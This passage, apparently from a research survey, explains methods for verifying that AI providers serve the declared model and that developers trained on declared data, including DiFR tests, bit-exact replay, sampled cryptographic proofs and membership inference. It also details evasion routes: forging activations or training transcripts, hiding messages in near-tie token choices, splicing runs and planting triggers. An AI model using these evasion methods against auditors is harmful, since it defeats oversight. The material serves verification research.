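Without the provider's random numbers, the verifier can only judge whether the logged tokens were plausible. The usual measure is cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave each token. Many different texts have the same cross-entropy, so a cheating provider can adjust its outputs to match the expected value. Karvonen and colleagues rounded the weights of Llama 3.1 8B to 4 bits and adjusted the temperature until the average cross-entropy matched the original model's. Detection based on cross-entropy then did little better than chance.

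Serving software only imitates randomness. A generator turns a starting number, the seed, into a fixed sequence of random-looking numbers, and anyone who runs the same generator with the same seed gets the same sequence. Most serving programs, including the open-source program vLLM, use these numbers in a procedure called Gumbel-Max sampling:

1. For each token i in the vocabulary, draw a number uᵢ between 0 and 1 and compute the Gumbel noise gᵢ = −ln(−ln uᵢ).
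2. Add T · gᵢ to the model's score for that token, where T is the temperature.
3. Output the token with the highest total.

Each seed allows only one correct token, but over many seeds each token is chosen with probability proportional to e^(score/T), as in ordinary sampling. Suppose "yes" has a score of 0.85 and "no" a score of 0, so that at a temperature of 1 the model answers "yes" 70% of the time. If the seed adds noise of 0.2 to "yes" and 1.5 to "no", the totals are 1.05 and 1.5, and the answer must be "no". A verifier without the seed would have to accept either answer.

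### Token-DiFR

Karvonen and colleagues built a test on this idea in November 2025 and called it Token-DiFR, for "divergence from reference". The verifier recomputes the totals with the shared seed, finds its own winning token, and gives the logged token the score

s = (total of the verifier's token) − (total of the logged token).

The score is 0 when the tokens match. In the example above, a logged "yes" would score 0.45. A small positive score may only mean that two tokens nearly tied and a rounding difference changed which one was chosen, but a large score is hard to explain by rounding. Some providers exclude unlikely tokens before sampling, and a logged token that the declared settings would have excluded gets an infinite score. The verifier caps each score so that a few extreme values do not dominate, averages the scores over a batch of tokens, and compares the average with a threshold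 derived from honest runs.

Over 98% of tokens typically match when the provider is honest, but the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B show that most tokens also match when it is not. The AUC in the table, the accuracy measure used earlier, is the chance that a batch from the altered setup scores higher than an honest one. H200 and A100 are two types of Nvidia GPU, and the KV cache stores the model's intermediate results for earlier tokens.

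| Provider's setup | Matching tokens | AUC with 300 tokens | AUC with 3,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, H200 like the verifier's | 99.9% | – | – |
| Honest, A100 | 97% | – | – |
| Weights rounded to 4 bits | 93% | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| KV cache rounded to 8 bits | 96% | 0.922 | 0.998 |
| Wrong seed | 85% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 99% | 0.556 | 0.702 |

Even the wrong seed leaves 85% of tokens unchanged, because at most positions one token is so probable that the noise rarely changes the choice. Rounding the weights shifts the scores slightly, which changes the chosen token only where the top two totals of score and noise were already close. The verifier therefore has to collect evidence over many tokens. An AUC of 0.999 also overstates how well the test works for an auditor who can tolerate few false alarms. When the AUC was restricted to false-alarm rates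 below 1%, it was 0.977 for the 4-bit weights with 300 tokens and 1.000 with 1,000 tokens.

For the smaller models Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, the test detected 4-bit weights or a wrong seed within 100 to 500 tokens. Subtler changes, such as an 8-bit KV cache, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. Mixing different GPUs and serving programs barely changed these results.

The type of GPU made a large difference for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. As the table shows, an A100 with the correct settings matched fewer tokens than an H200 running at the wrong temperature, so a verifier who has to accept both types of GPU cannot reliably detect that change in temperature. A verifier with the same hardware and software as the provider can detect it within a few thousand tokens.

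An honest run of this model on Hugging Face's software matched only 95% of tokens, and its largest deviations were comparable to those caused by an 8-bit KV cache. Karvonen and colleagues excluded that software from their main honest group. A verifier also has to decide before an audit which software to count as honest, because a provider's claim to serve "the model" does not specify how much numerical variation customers should accept.

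Averaging can also hide rare faults. In one experiment, a simulated bug ignored the model's scores for 1% of tokens and picked at random between the two most likely options. The test's average score did not reveal this bug in Qwen3-30B-A3B, but a version that counted only the most extreme scores detected it with 10,000 tokens.

The same problem arises if a provider diverts a small share of its requests to another model. The verifier can score each answer separately, because 300 tokens are usually enough to recognise 4-bit weights. If 1% of answers from the claimed model and nearly all diverted answers fail at the chosen threshold, the verifier needs roughly 1,600 answers to detect a diversion of 1%, by the earlier calculation for imperfect checks.

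### What the provider has to disclose

For Token-DiFR, the verifier needs the weights, the sampling code and the seed. Someone other than the provider should choose the seed. Otherwise the provider could generate several answers with different seeds and log the one it preferred, since any of them would pass the check. Karvonen and colleagues did not test the method on speculative decoding, a common way to speed up generation in which a small model drafts tokens and the large model checks them. A provider that uses speculative decoding would also have to log how it chose each token.

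At temperature 0, the noise term disappears and the provider should always output the token with the highest score, so a customer can check an open-weight model without a seed. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues sent 2,000 prompts to each of five providers of Llama 3.1 8B. Groq's answers were close to those of the 16-bit reference, and SiliconFlow's were consistent with the 8-bit version it advertised. The other three deviated more, but two used an older chat template, which probably explains much of the difference. A dishonest provider could pass this check by running the right model only for requests at temperature 0.

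### Comparing activations

Token-DiFR gives a score of 0 whenever the provider's token matches the verifier's, no matter how different the underlying computations were. Karvonen and colleagues' second method, Activation-DiFR, compares the computations directly. For each token, the model produces a list of D internal values, called activations. D is at least 4,096 in modern language models, so logging every list in full would take a lot of storage.

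The provider and the verifier use a shared seed to generate the same random matrix P with k rows and D columns, where k might be 8. The provider logs the k numbers in Pa, where a is its list of activations. The verifier runs the same text through the model, obtains its own activations â, and measures the distance between Pa and Pâ.

Each logged number is a random weighted sum of all D activations, so a change in any activation almost always changes the logged number. The rows of P are perpendicular and have length 1, and the squared distance between two short lists of logged numbers is on average k/D times the squared distance between the full lists of activations. This works much like Freivalds' check of a matrix product, with a tolerance for rounding.

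Activation-DiFR detected 4-bit weights in Qwen3-30B-A3B with an AUC above 0.999 using two tokens. Detecting an 8-bit KV cache took up to about 20 tokens. The method often needed less than one byte of storage per token when the provider and the verifier used the same type of GPU, and several bytes when they did not.

Matching activations do not prove that the model wrote the text. A provider can run the declared model once over any text, including one written by a person or a cheaper model, and log the activations. A replay will then match perfectly, because the verifier does the same computation on the same text. For the same reason, when the provider sampled with the wrong seed in experiments, Activation-DiFR did no better than chance at false-alarm rates below 1%, even with 16 tokens.

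Karvonen and colleagues argue that such a forgery would not save the provider money, because it would still have to run the full model. But by their own estimate, a pass over finished text is several times as fast as generating it, so a provider could still save some computation by having a small model write the answers and using the large one only to produce activations. Karvonen and colleagues recommend using both methods where the stakes are high, because Token-DiFR checks that the tokens follow from the declared model and seed.

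### Where the noise comes from

Both tests need a threshold because the result of a floating-point computation depends on the order of its operations. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each 0.4 is rounded away, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101.

A GPU splits a long sum into blocks, adds up the blocks in parallel and then combines the results. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the way the GPU splits the sum depends on the batch size, which is the number of requests the server processes together. A customer can therefore send the same prompt twice and get different answers because other customers were sending more requests the second time.

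The company Thinking Machines Lab, in an analysis quoted by Willison (2025), found that outputs differ mainly because changes in load change the batch size. A common alternative explanation was that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order. The 80 different outputs mentioned earlier come from the lab's experiment with a Qwen3 model. The software always chose the highest-scoring token, but rounding can decide a near tie either way, and the text differs from then on.

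One remedy is to rewrite the kernels, the routines that run on the GPU, so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines Lab published such kernels, and LMSYS built them into its serving program SGLang. The kernels initially reduced throughput by about 20%, though DeepSeek reports little overhead for its own versions.

### Reproducing an answer bit for bit

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, left the serving software unchanged and recorded the conditions of each run instead. Repeated runs gave results that were identical to the last bit when all of the following were the same:

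- the GPU model
- the weights, in the exact format that the provider serves
- the way the provider divides the model among several GPUs
- the versions of all software, including any custom kernels
- the batch size at each step.

The first four rarely change while a service is running, and the batch size adds one whole number per step to the log. If the server reads new prompts and writes answers in the same step, the log must also include the length of each text. The contents of the other requests in the batch made no difference, and neither did using a different GPU of the same model.

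The verifier can re-run outputs without the kind of GPU that produced them. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on ordinary processors and imitates every rounding step of several Nvidia GPUs. In a test on the attention part of one layer of Qwen3 4B, using a 4,000-token text, all 71 million intermediate values matched the GPU's exactly.

With exact replay, the verifier doesn't need thresholds or calibration runs. An accurate record of an honest computation always passes, so the simple detection bound applies. Cankaya calculates that replaying 3,200 randomly chosen sequences gives a 96% chance of catching a provider that misreports 0.1% of its records. If each sequence has 6,000 tokens and the model uses 100 billion parameters per token, this would keep about three server processors busy for a day, or at least 30 when the extra computation needed to imitate a GPU is included. The provider can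 log a hash of the last layer's activations at the last token instead of storing every intermediate value, because those activations depend on all the earlier computation.

A tolerance for noise also gives a dishonest provider some freedom. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, it could pick the one that encodes part of a hidden message and blame the choice on rounding. Exact replay removes this excuse if the verifier also knows the sampling code and the seed.

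The rounding errors can be evidence of hidden work. If a provider adds unreported requests to a batch, the larger batch usually changes the rounding in the reported ones. This evidence is patchy, because some neighbouring batch sizes gave identical results, and batch size stopped affecting the rounding when the model read prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens. Kernels that give the same result for every batch size remove this evidence. They make replay easier, but a verifier worried about hidden requests may prefer that the provider not use them.

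Exact replay fails if a kernel uses atomic additions, in which parallel threads add their partial results to a shared total in whatever order they finish. This order varies between runs, and the log does not include it. Cankaya found this problem only in certain kernels for models whose weights are stored as integers. One version of Qwen3 8B gave varying results with one kernel and identical results with another, so a provider can sometimes fix the problem by switching kernels. A dishonest provider could switch back to have an excuse for mismatched results, so the two sides would have to agree in advance on which kernels are allowed.

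Exact replay also depends on detailed and accurate records. A wrong software version in the log can make an honest provider fail the check, since a major update to Nvidia's libraries changed internal values by 1% to 5%. Cankaya's imitation program does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models or other manufacturers' chips. However, the mixture-of-experts models that avoided atomic additions gave identical results when rerun on GPUs. Karvonen and colleagues expect statistical tests to remain necessary where providers use different hardware and custom kernels. An inspector with access to a data centre's records could use exact replay, but a customer who sees only an API usually lacks the information it requires.

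### Opening part of a committed computation

Replay requires the weights and enough hardware to run the model. The sampling protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* requires neither. The verifier holds only a commitment to the weights. For each request, the provider also commits to the trace, which consists of the activations of all the network's units. The check then works as follows:

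1. After receiving the commitment to the trace, the verifier sends a random number. This number determines a path that starts at a random output unit and moves back one layer at a time, each time to a random unit among those that feed the current one.
2. For each unit j on the path, the provider opens its activation aⱼ, the activations aᵢ of all the units that feed it, and the weights wᵢⱼ between them.
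3. The verifier checks these values against the two commitments, and checks that aⱼ = φ(Σ wᵢⱼaᵢ), where φ is the function that the unit applies to its total input.
4. The verifier accepts if every check along the path succeeds.

For Llama-2-7B, the provider sends about 3.4 megabytes per path, and the verifier takes 12 milliseconds to check them. The openings reveal some of the weights and activations, so the method does not suit a provider that wants to keep all of them secret.

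Checking scattered units would be simpler but less effective, because related models do nearly the same thing in their early layers. A path always passes through the late layers, where the models differ most, and ends at the input, which the verifier knows. In an experiment with the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B, the average discrepancy grew from 0.013 in the first of 32 blocks to 0.267 in the last. Every path tested showed a measurable difference.

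These results apply to a provider that runs a different model and honestly commits to what that model computed. A more determined provider could forge the trace. An attempt to forge it with gradient descent, the optimisation method used in training, failed on all of the roughly 3.5 million paths tested. But a single path will almost always miss a forgery in which the provider computes everything correctly up to some layer, changes the activation of one unit, and continues correctly from the changed value. Only that unit's own check fails, and a random path includes the unit with probability 1/N if its layer has N units. For a layer of 4,096 units, the verifier would need about 12,300 paths to reduce the miss rate to 5%.

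This forgery saves no computation, because the provider has to run the declared model to carry it out. The protocol is therefore better at catching a provider that wants to cut costs than one that wants to manipulate particular answers. Preventing arbitrary forgeries of a language model's trace remains an open problem for this method.

The same paper describes another protocol, in which two servers perform the computation and at least one of them is honest. If their answers differ, the verifier repeatedly halves the stretch of computation in dispute until it finds a single step it can check itself. The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the model's size.

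### Computation that nobody logged

Re-running a sample shows whether the records fit the declared model, but it cannot reveal computation that the provider never recorded. A provider could log only the answers it produced with the declared model while running a different model for other customers on the same machines. To show that the log is complete, the verifier needs information that the provider does not control.

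Each customer knows which requests it sent and can ask the provider to prove that the committed log contains them. This does not help with work that the provider does for itself or for customers who collude with it.

For agreements between rival states, Cankaya proposes recording the traffic instead of relying on the provider's log. Simple devices on the network cables would hash everything that enters or leaves a group of servers and send only the hashes to the verifier. The verifier would later pick some of the hashes at random. The provider would then have to produce the matching traffic inside a secure facility and show which computation caused it by re-running that computation. An answer missing from the provider's log would still have passed through the cable, so the random sample could include it.

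Computation that sends nothing out would not show up in the traffic, so Cankaya suggests that the verifier could also fill a machine's spare memory with random data and ask for pieces of it at unpredictable times. A machine that had secretly used the space for something else would have to fetch the data from elsewhere and reply late. Both proposals depend on guards and inspections to keep anyone from bypassing the equipment, and both still need engineering work. As far as Cankaya knows, nobody has yet shown that response times measured over a network can distinguish one server's memory from another's.

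## Re-running a sample of training steps

Replaying outputs can show that the declared weights produced an answer, but not how the developer produced the weights. To check a claim about a model's training history, a verifier can similarly rerun some of the logged training steps.

To let a verifier re-run training steps, the developer hands over a training transcript, which contains the data in the order used, the training code, the settings and the saved checkpoints. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues proposed such a check, called Proof-of-Learning, in 2021. It was meant to settle who owns a model, so it only had to resist forgers who use less computation than the original training took. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) adapted the idea to show which data a developer used, and called the result Proof-of-Training-Data. This is harder, because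 a developer who wants to hide forbidden data may be willing to use more computation on the forgery than on the training itself.

### Replaying a segment

The training steps between two neighbouring checkpoints form a segment. To check one, the verifier loads the first checkpoint, trains on the declared data, and compares the result with the next reported checkpoint. Numerical noise keeps the two from matching exactly, so the verifier calculates

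error = (distance between the recomputed and the reported checkpoint) / (average distance of the two from the starting checkpoint),

where the distance is the square root of the summed squared differences between weights. If both checkpoints lie 10 units from the start and 0.2 units from each other, the error is 2%. The segment passes if the error is below a tolerance, which the verifier can set by repeating honest segments and seeing how much they vary. Each replay starts from a reported checkpoint, so the noise does not build up over the whole run.

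Replaying everything would be far too expensive. A government that did so would need as much computing power for audits as all AI developers combined, as Choi and colleagues point out. Suppose a run has 1,000 segments of equal length, and the verifier wants a 95% chance of replaying at least one false segment:

| False segments | Segments to replay | Share of the original training compute |
|---|---|---|
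| 500 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 10 | 258 | 26% |
| 1 | 950 | 95% |

A verifier can catch a developer who invented half the transcript by re-running a few randomly chosen segments. But if the developer faked only one segment, the verifier has to re-run almost all of the training to catch it. Choi and colleagues therefore added two tools that need so little compute that the verifier can use them on every segment.

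### The memorization test

A language model is slightly better at predicting text it has just trained on than similar text it has not trained on. The loss measures how badly a model predicts a text. Choi and colleagues define the memorization of a training item as the average loss on held-out text minus the loss on that item. If the average loss on held-out text is 3.2 and the loss on the item is 3.1, the item's memorization is 0.1.

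In an honest transcript, memorization of a segment's data is close to zero before the segment, jumps at the checkpoint right after it, and then slowly fades. Forged checkpoints do not show this jump. To look for it, the verifier only has to run the model on a small sample of the segment's data, which takes much less compute than retraining.

The same measurements put an upper limit on the share of declared data that the developer skipped. The verifier calculates how much the memorization of each item rose during the segment, and finds the level below which 10% of held-out items fall. Skipped items behave like held-out text, so about 10% of them would also fall below that level. Suppose only 4% of the segment's declared items do. The developer can then have skipped at most about 40% of the declared items, because a larger number of skipped items would push the figure above 4% on their own.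 The verifier can use these limits to choose which segments to replay, though a high limit does not prove that the developer skipped anything.

### Tying the data order to the data

Neither tool prevents a developer from finding an innocent dataset that actually produces the same final weights. The simplest way is to claim that the finished model was the random starting point. A more sophisticated forger who knows the current weights can design or reorder training examples so that the next update moves the weights in any direction they choose, such as towards the finished model.

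To prevent both, Choi and colleagues require the developer to generate the starting weights and the data order from a seed:

seed = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(d_a), r).

Here H is a cryptographic hash function, d₁ to d_a are the items in the dataset, and r is a 32-bit number that the developer picks, which allows several experiments on the same data. Changing one character of one item changes the seed, which changes the starting weights and the order of the training data. A forger who edits an item to steer an update therefore cannot know which weights the model will have when it reaches that item.

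The verifier recomputes the seed and checks that the memorization pattern fits the resulting order. If the developer had used some other order, each item from a segment would have a 50% chance of a larger rise in memorization than the median training item. At least 70 of 100 sampled items would then be above the median only about once in 25,000 tries.

Choi and colleagues give only an informal argument that a forger cannot find a second dataset. The argument fails for a model with a single linear layer, because training ends near the same weights wherever it starts. In deeper networks, reordering the hidden units gives an enormous number of equally good sets of weights, usually far apart, so training from a random start is very unlikely to reach the set the forger needs.

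The seed also has to exist before training starts, which rules out reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own training data as it learns. Choi and colleagues' method can handle data that arrives in large batches, with a new seed for each batch, but not data that depends on the model's latest weights. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as increasingly important to the capabilities of leading models, which makes this gap more serious.

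### Which false transcripts the tests caught

Choi and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on about 8.8 billion tokens over 18,000 steps, saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They also used checkpoints of Pythia models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters. Pythia is a family of open models released with the exact order of their training data. The jump in memorization appeared in both GPT-2 and Pythia and was clearer in larger models. In the smallest Pythia model, the jump became hard to see near the end of training, when each update changes the weights very little.

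A sample of 1% of the data was usually enough. Testing every segment at this rate means calculating losses for the equivalent of 4% of the training data, because the verifier needs several comparison sets. Calculating a loss takes about a third as much compute as training on the same item, so the tests add about 1.3% to the compute of the original run, not counting the compute needed to replay segments.

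One false transcript switched from one GPT-2 run to another after the ninth checkpoint, which would let a developer hide everything the second run had learned before then. The weights changed by an unusually large amount at the switch, and the later checkpoints showed no trace of the data reported before it. A forger can conceal the large change by inserting weighted averages of the two checkpoints between them. These averages also produced a smooth curve of losses on held-out text, but the memorization test showed that they had not memorized the data they had supposedly just seen.

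The tests also detected when developers skipped data. For GPT-2, the limit described above separated honest segments from segments missing as little as 5% of the data. For the smallest Pythia model, the limit was too loose to be useful.

Undeclared extra data is harder to detect. The memorization test cannot find it, because the verifier does not have the extra items to test. When Choi and colleagues added 50% more web text or 5% program code to one segment, a 1% sample showed no difference, but replaying the segment revealed both additions. The extra training also moved the weights unusually far, so the verifier knew which segment to replay.

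A developer could suppress that signal by leaving out as much declared data as it adds. It could also add a modest amount of data to a few segments, which neither the memorization test nor the size of the weight changes would reveal. The verifier could then find those segments only by chance, as in the last two rows of the table. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot yet detect copyright violations or planted triggers, which may need only a little data.

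### Logging and checking every update

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, have the developer's own machines do the replay during training. Their software logs every update to the weights and immediately re-runs a random 1% of them, so the verifier only has to check the log. For each update, the software does the following:

1. Before the update, it records fingerprints of the weights, the data and the optimizer state, which is the information that the training algorithm carries over from earlier updates.
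2. After the update, it records fingerprints of the new weights and the new optimizer state.
3. It derives a random number from these records, which decides whether to check the update.
4. If so, it restores the old state, re-runs the update, and compares the fingerprint of the weights, the full optimizer state and one randomly chosen weight.
5. It signs the record, together with a hash of the previous one, using a key that it never uses again.

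The verifier checks that the signatures are valid, that each update starts where the last one ended, and that the finished model matches the log. The verifier can also look up a passage in the fingerprints of the data. If the log is genuine and the passage does not appear in it, the developer did not train on that passage during the run, which memorization tests cannot show.

The fingerprint of the weights has to tolerate small rounding differences, since the verifier may recompute it on other hardware. The software therefore multiplies each row of a weight matrix by a fixed random matrix with fewer columns. Take a row of three weights and a single column with the entries 1, 2 and −1. Changing one weight always changes the result, but changing two can leave it the same, for example if the first weight rises by 0.2 and the second falls by 0.1. With l columns, a tamperer has to change at least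 l + 1 weights in the same row to leave the fingerprint unchanged, so it reveals tampering with only a few weights.

The mathematical guarantee is nevertheless weak for large models. Suppose the random matrix has 100 columns, and an attacker changes 101 of 2 billion weights in a way that preserves the fingerprint. The software detects this only if it selects that update and then compares one of the 101 weights. The guaranteed chance of detection is about 5 in 10 billion. Actual attacks were much easier to detect than this suggests. Liu and Sharma tried to change the behaviour of a 100-million-parameter model on chosen texts without changing its fingerprint, and the fingerprint exposed every altered model they reported.

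Undeclared data is easier to catch, because training on it usually changes most of the weights and the optimizer state. When it does, replaying the affected update will reveal it. If the software has a 1% chance of checking each update, it has a 1% chance of catching a developer who tampers with one update and a 95% chance of catching a developer who tampers with 299. These chances are the same whether the run has ten thousand updates or a million.

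In tests, Liu and Sharma almost always detected undeclared data when there was as much of it as earlier research had found could corrupt a model. But they spread the extra data evenly over the run. A developer who packed it into a few updates would be much less likely to get caught, although the data might also have less effect.

For a model with 2.02 billion parameters on two GPUs, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. These conditions are favourable because GPUs that share a model spend part of their time exchanging data, and the software can do its copying during that time.

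The method depends on a component that draws the random numbers and signs the log, but this component runs on the machines of the developer being checked. Liu and Sharma's proof assumes a cryptographically secure way to confirm that the component ran correctly. Their working version instead uses a program with scrambled code and hidden keys, and assumes the developer cannot extract the keys or imitate or alter the program. A developer who managed this could sign a log of training that never took place.

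Little evidence supports this assumption. Liu and Sharma gave an AI coding agent a packaged copy of the software and asked it to forge a log, which it failed to do in eight hours. They describe this as a minimal exercise, not a professional security audit. The signing component also runs in the same Python program as the developer's code, and they call their protection against interference "best-effort". A verifier facing a well-funded opponent would have reason to insist on hardware it controls or a full cryptographic proof.

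The log also does not cover what happened before it began. If the developer starts from an existing model, the verifier needs other evidence about how that model was trained.

### Replay by outside auditors

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) considers a customer who pays a provider to fine-tune a model. The provider saves checkpoints at regular intervals and commits to all of them with a Merkle tree. A public random value then determines which intervals a committee replays.

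The main change from Proof-of-Learning is that the committee compares gradients at the replayed and reported checkpoints instead of measuring a single distance between their weights. A single distance can hide a change concentrated in a few weights. The gradient shows how the loss responds to a small change in each weight. The committee sorts the differences between the two gradients by size and checks that they stay below a limit at each percentile. Su and colleagues set the limits at three times the differences they measured between honest runs on ten types of GPU.

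They tested this with a provider that nudged the model towards wrong answers on chosen examples, as strongly as each check allowed. On the Qwen3-4B model with 2,000 steps per interval, the attack succeeded every time against the distance check and never against the gradient check. It succeeded 86% of the time with or without their version of the memorization test. Honest providers failed the gradient check at most 1.1% of the time, and that highest rate occurred when the limits came from a different dataset.

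These results apply only to intervals that the committee replays. If a run of a million steps is divided into 500 intervals of 2,000 steps, a 5% audit replays 25 of them. A provider that falsifies one interval goes undetected 95% of the time, and one that falsifies 50 goes undetected about 7% of the time. Su and colleagues estimate that this audit adds 14.3% to the computation when the provider trains only 25 million of the model's 4 billion parameters. Saving one checkpoint per interval instead of one per step reduces storage from 90.6 tebibytes to 46.5 gibibytes.

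To deter a provider from taking this chance, Su and colleagues require a deposit, which the provider loses if caught cheating. In their example, the deposit is about $493 if the committee audits 5% of the intervals and $2,436 if it audits 1%. The deposit has to exceed whatever the provider would gain from cheating, and that gain is hard to estimate if the provider wants to plant a trigger rather than save computation. The method also requires an honest majority on the committee, whose members see the training data.

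Nguyen and colleagues tested whether statistics recorded during training could replace replay. In their experiments on small models (at most 500,000 parameters), a forger trained for part of the run and filled in the rest by copying earlier statistics with a little noise added. The three statistical detectors they tried barely distinguished these forgeries from honest runs. Given one of each, the detectors scored the forgery as more suspicious at most 56% of the time.

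Replaying ten random segments worked much better. It caught every forger who fabricated half of the run but missed 31% to 49% of those who fabricated a tenth, depending on the type of model. By the detection bound, replaying 29 segments would catch at least 95% of forgers who fabricated a tenth. If only one segment was altered, it had just a 1.5% to 12% chance of being among the ten.

Numerical noise made some of these checks less reliable. For one type of image model, the tolerance had to be as high as 0.84 in some cases, on a scale where 1 is the error of a segment that the forger never computed. One segment with 35 genuine steps out of 50 passed because its error of 0.58 was below the tolerance of 0.65.

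To save storage, Nguyen and colleagues' design reveals the chosen segments after each pass through the data, so that the developer can delete the others. Once all ten draws have appeared, the developer knows that nobody will check the rest of the run. Nguyen and colleagues suggest drawing each segment independently, so that the developer can't use earlier draws to predict later ones. The verifier should also confirm that the segments form one run ending at the submitted model, which the design does not yet require.

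Replaying the ten training segments took less than 1.5 seconds. But full verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as retraining, mainly because the verifier trains its own model for comparison.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof covering every training step would avoid the limits of sampling and keep the data and weights secret. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a proof that fails, except with negligible probability, if the developer swaps in a forbidden example or skips or reorders a single update.

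Researchers have worked on such proofs since at least 2023, when *zkDL* claimed the first zero-knowledge proof of deep-learning training. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), developers can now combine proofs of individual steps into one certificate for a whole run. The main obstacle is the time it takes to produce the proofs. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite a system that takes about 250 seconds to prove one fine-tuning step for a 13-billion-parameter model. At that speed, proving 10,000 steps one after another would take about 29 days.

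*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) explains that some systems reduce computation by proving only a random sample of the training steps. The detection bound then applies again. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* describes another type of proof, for which the amount of computation does not depend on the number of steps. This proof shows that a committed checkpoint reaches a claimed score on inputs the auditor chooses, but not that the developer carried out each step as declared.

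Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a sampled proof for the largest training runs. The developer commits to the dataset, the starting weights and the model's design. During training, the developer's GPUs hash six intermediate results per layer at every step, and devices on the network cables hash the traffic between servers. An auditor can then pick a step, one of its intermediate results, and 4,605 random entries from that result. The developer re-runs the step and proves that those entries follow from the committed values, using the same floating-point arithmetic as the GPUs.

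If at least 1% of the entries in that result are wrong, the chance of missing them all is about 10^−20. This figure excludes the risk that the auditor never picks a false step, and that risk is the same as in random replay.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the method would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model with 405 billion parameters, mostly because the GPUs would have to add numbers in a fixed order. Nobody has built the system yet, and the researchers expect a deployable proof of concept to take about 36 months. Of the 13 open problems they list, the riskiest is proving the backward pass, the part of training that calculates the gradients, for a model with at least a million parameters. If that were infeasible, they would have to redesign the protocol. The proposal does not yet cover reinforcement learning, mixture-of-experts models or training spread across several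 data centres.

### When the prover is a state

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how a state could deceive a verifier by writing training code designed to pass a replay. For example, the state could encode the finished weights in the "training data" and have the code copy them into the model. A verifier who ran this code would get exactly the logged result, even though no training had taken place.

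As a defence, Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier accept only code with a fixed structure, in which each update adds a simple function of the gradients to the weights. The verifier would then recompute the gradients with its own code. AI models could also inspect the code and data for anything suspicious. Baker and colleagues list reliable tests for deceptive code and data among unsolved research problems.

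A state could also join parts of two genuine runs. Only the joins would be false, and a random sample would probably miss them. Baker and colleagues therefore favour testing every segment with methods that need little computation, like those of Choi and colleagues, but note that these methods have been tried in only a few experiments and that new attacks could defeat them. For reinforcement learning, the verifier would also need some other way to confirm that the state had not generated the data in order to steer the weights.

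Replay also misses training runs that the state keeps secret. To find those, inspectors could estimate how much computing a data centre has done, for example from its power use, and compare it with the declared work. But AI chips may use anywhere from less than 1% to about 90% of their capacity, and power use does not translate simply into computation. A state could also exaggerate its declared work by reporting the same job twice or padding the reported code with calculations it never ran. This accounting would miss hidden data centres, so finding them would depend on other sources, such as intelligence agencies and whistleblowers.

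Rival states would also be unwilling to share their weights, data and code with each other, so the replay would have to run on a computing cluster whose chips and software both sides trust. Baker and colleagues list building such clusters among the other unsolved problems. They expect that states will probably be able to evade checks based on chips and sensors until there is substantial progress on these problems. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could start sooner, but it is unclear how well they would work against a state determined to cheat.

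## Showing from a finished model what data it was trained on

Authors who suspect that a company trained a model on their books, and researchers who suspect that a model was trained on the answers to a benchmark, rarely see a training transcript. They have only the finished model, and sometimes only its API. They can't use the memorization test described above, because it requires checkpoints from before and after the model was trained on the data.

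### The loss on a single text

Membership inference tests whether a particular text was in a model's training data. Training lowers a model's loss on the texts it uses, so the verifier compares the loss on the disputed text with the loss expected if the developer had not used it. A low loss means little by itself, because any good model predicts a nursery rhyme more easily than a page of serial numbers.

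The most direct way to find the expected loss is to train comparison models without the text. Suppose their average loss on it is 3.20, and the disputed model's loss is 3.05. That gap of 0.15 is unusually large if the comparison models' losses differ from each other by only about 0.02, but not if they differ by 0.2.

LiRA, one of the strongest tests of this kind, checks whether the disputed model more closely resembles models trained with the text or models trained without it. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained over 4,000 models with up to 1 billion parameters to test LiRA. Under ordinary training conditions, with one pass over the data, the AUC stayed below 0.7. For the largest model it was 0.553, only slightly better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

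Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured how much of a trace a document leaves in a model trained on it once. They repeated a 50-billion-token stage of training for OLMo 2 1B, an open model whose developers released the training data and its exact order. They paired unused documents by source, length and difficulty, then inserted one from each pair, chosen at random, in place of existing passages. For comparison, they used the model from the developers' own run, which was trained on the same data except for the replaced passages.

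Training on an inserted document once raised the probability of its tokens by about 2.2% relative to its partner, on average over 4,832 pairs. This effect was clear but smaller than the variation between documents. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the test identified only 3.8% of the inserted documents. Allowing for the noise in each document's score raised this to 8.8%. If one candidate document in 500 had been in the training data, more than 99% of the documents flagged by the basic test would have been false positives.

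Some texts are easier to recognise. With a separate threshold for each source, the test detected 52% of short StackExchange posts at the same false-alarm rate. For scientific papers, the detection rate rose from 6% with one copy in the training data to 79% with eight, although the eight-copy group contained only about 100 pairs.

### Why a membership test is not a proof

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that even a much better test could not settle a lawsuit. Their argument runs as follows:

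1. To convince a judge, the accuser has to show that the test has a low false-alarm rate.
2. This rate is a probability over models. It is the share of models that the test would accuse if the developer trained many of them on the same data without the disputed text.
3. Estimating it requires a sample of such models.
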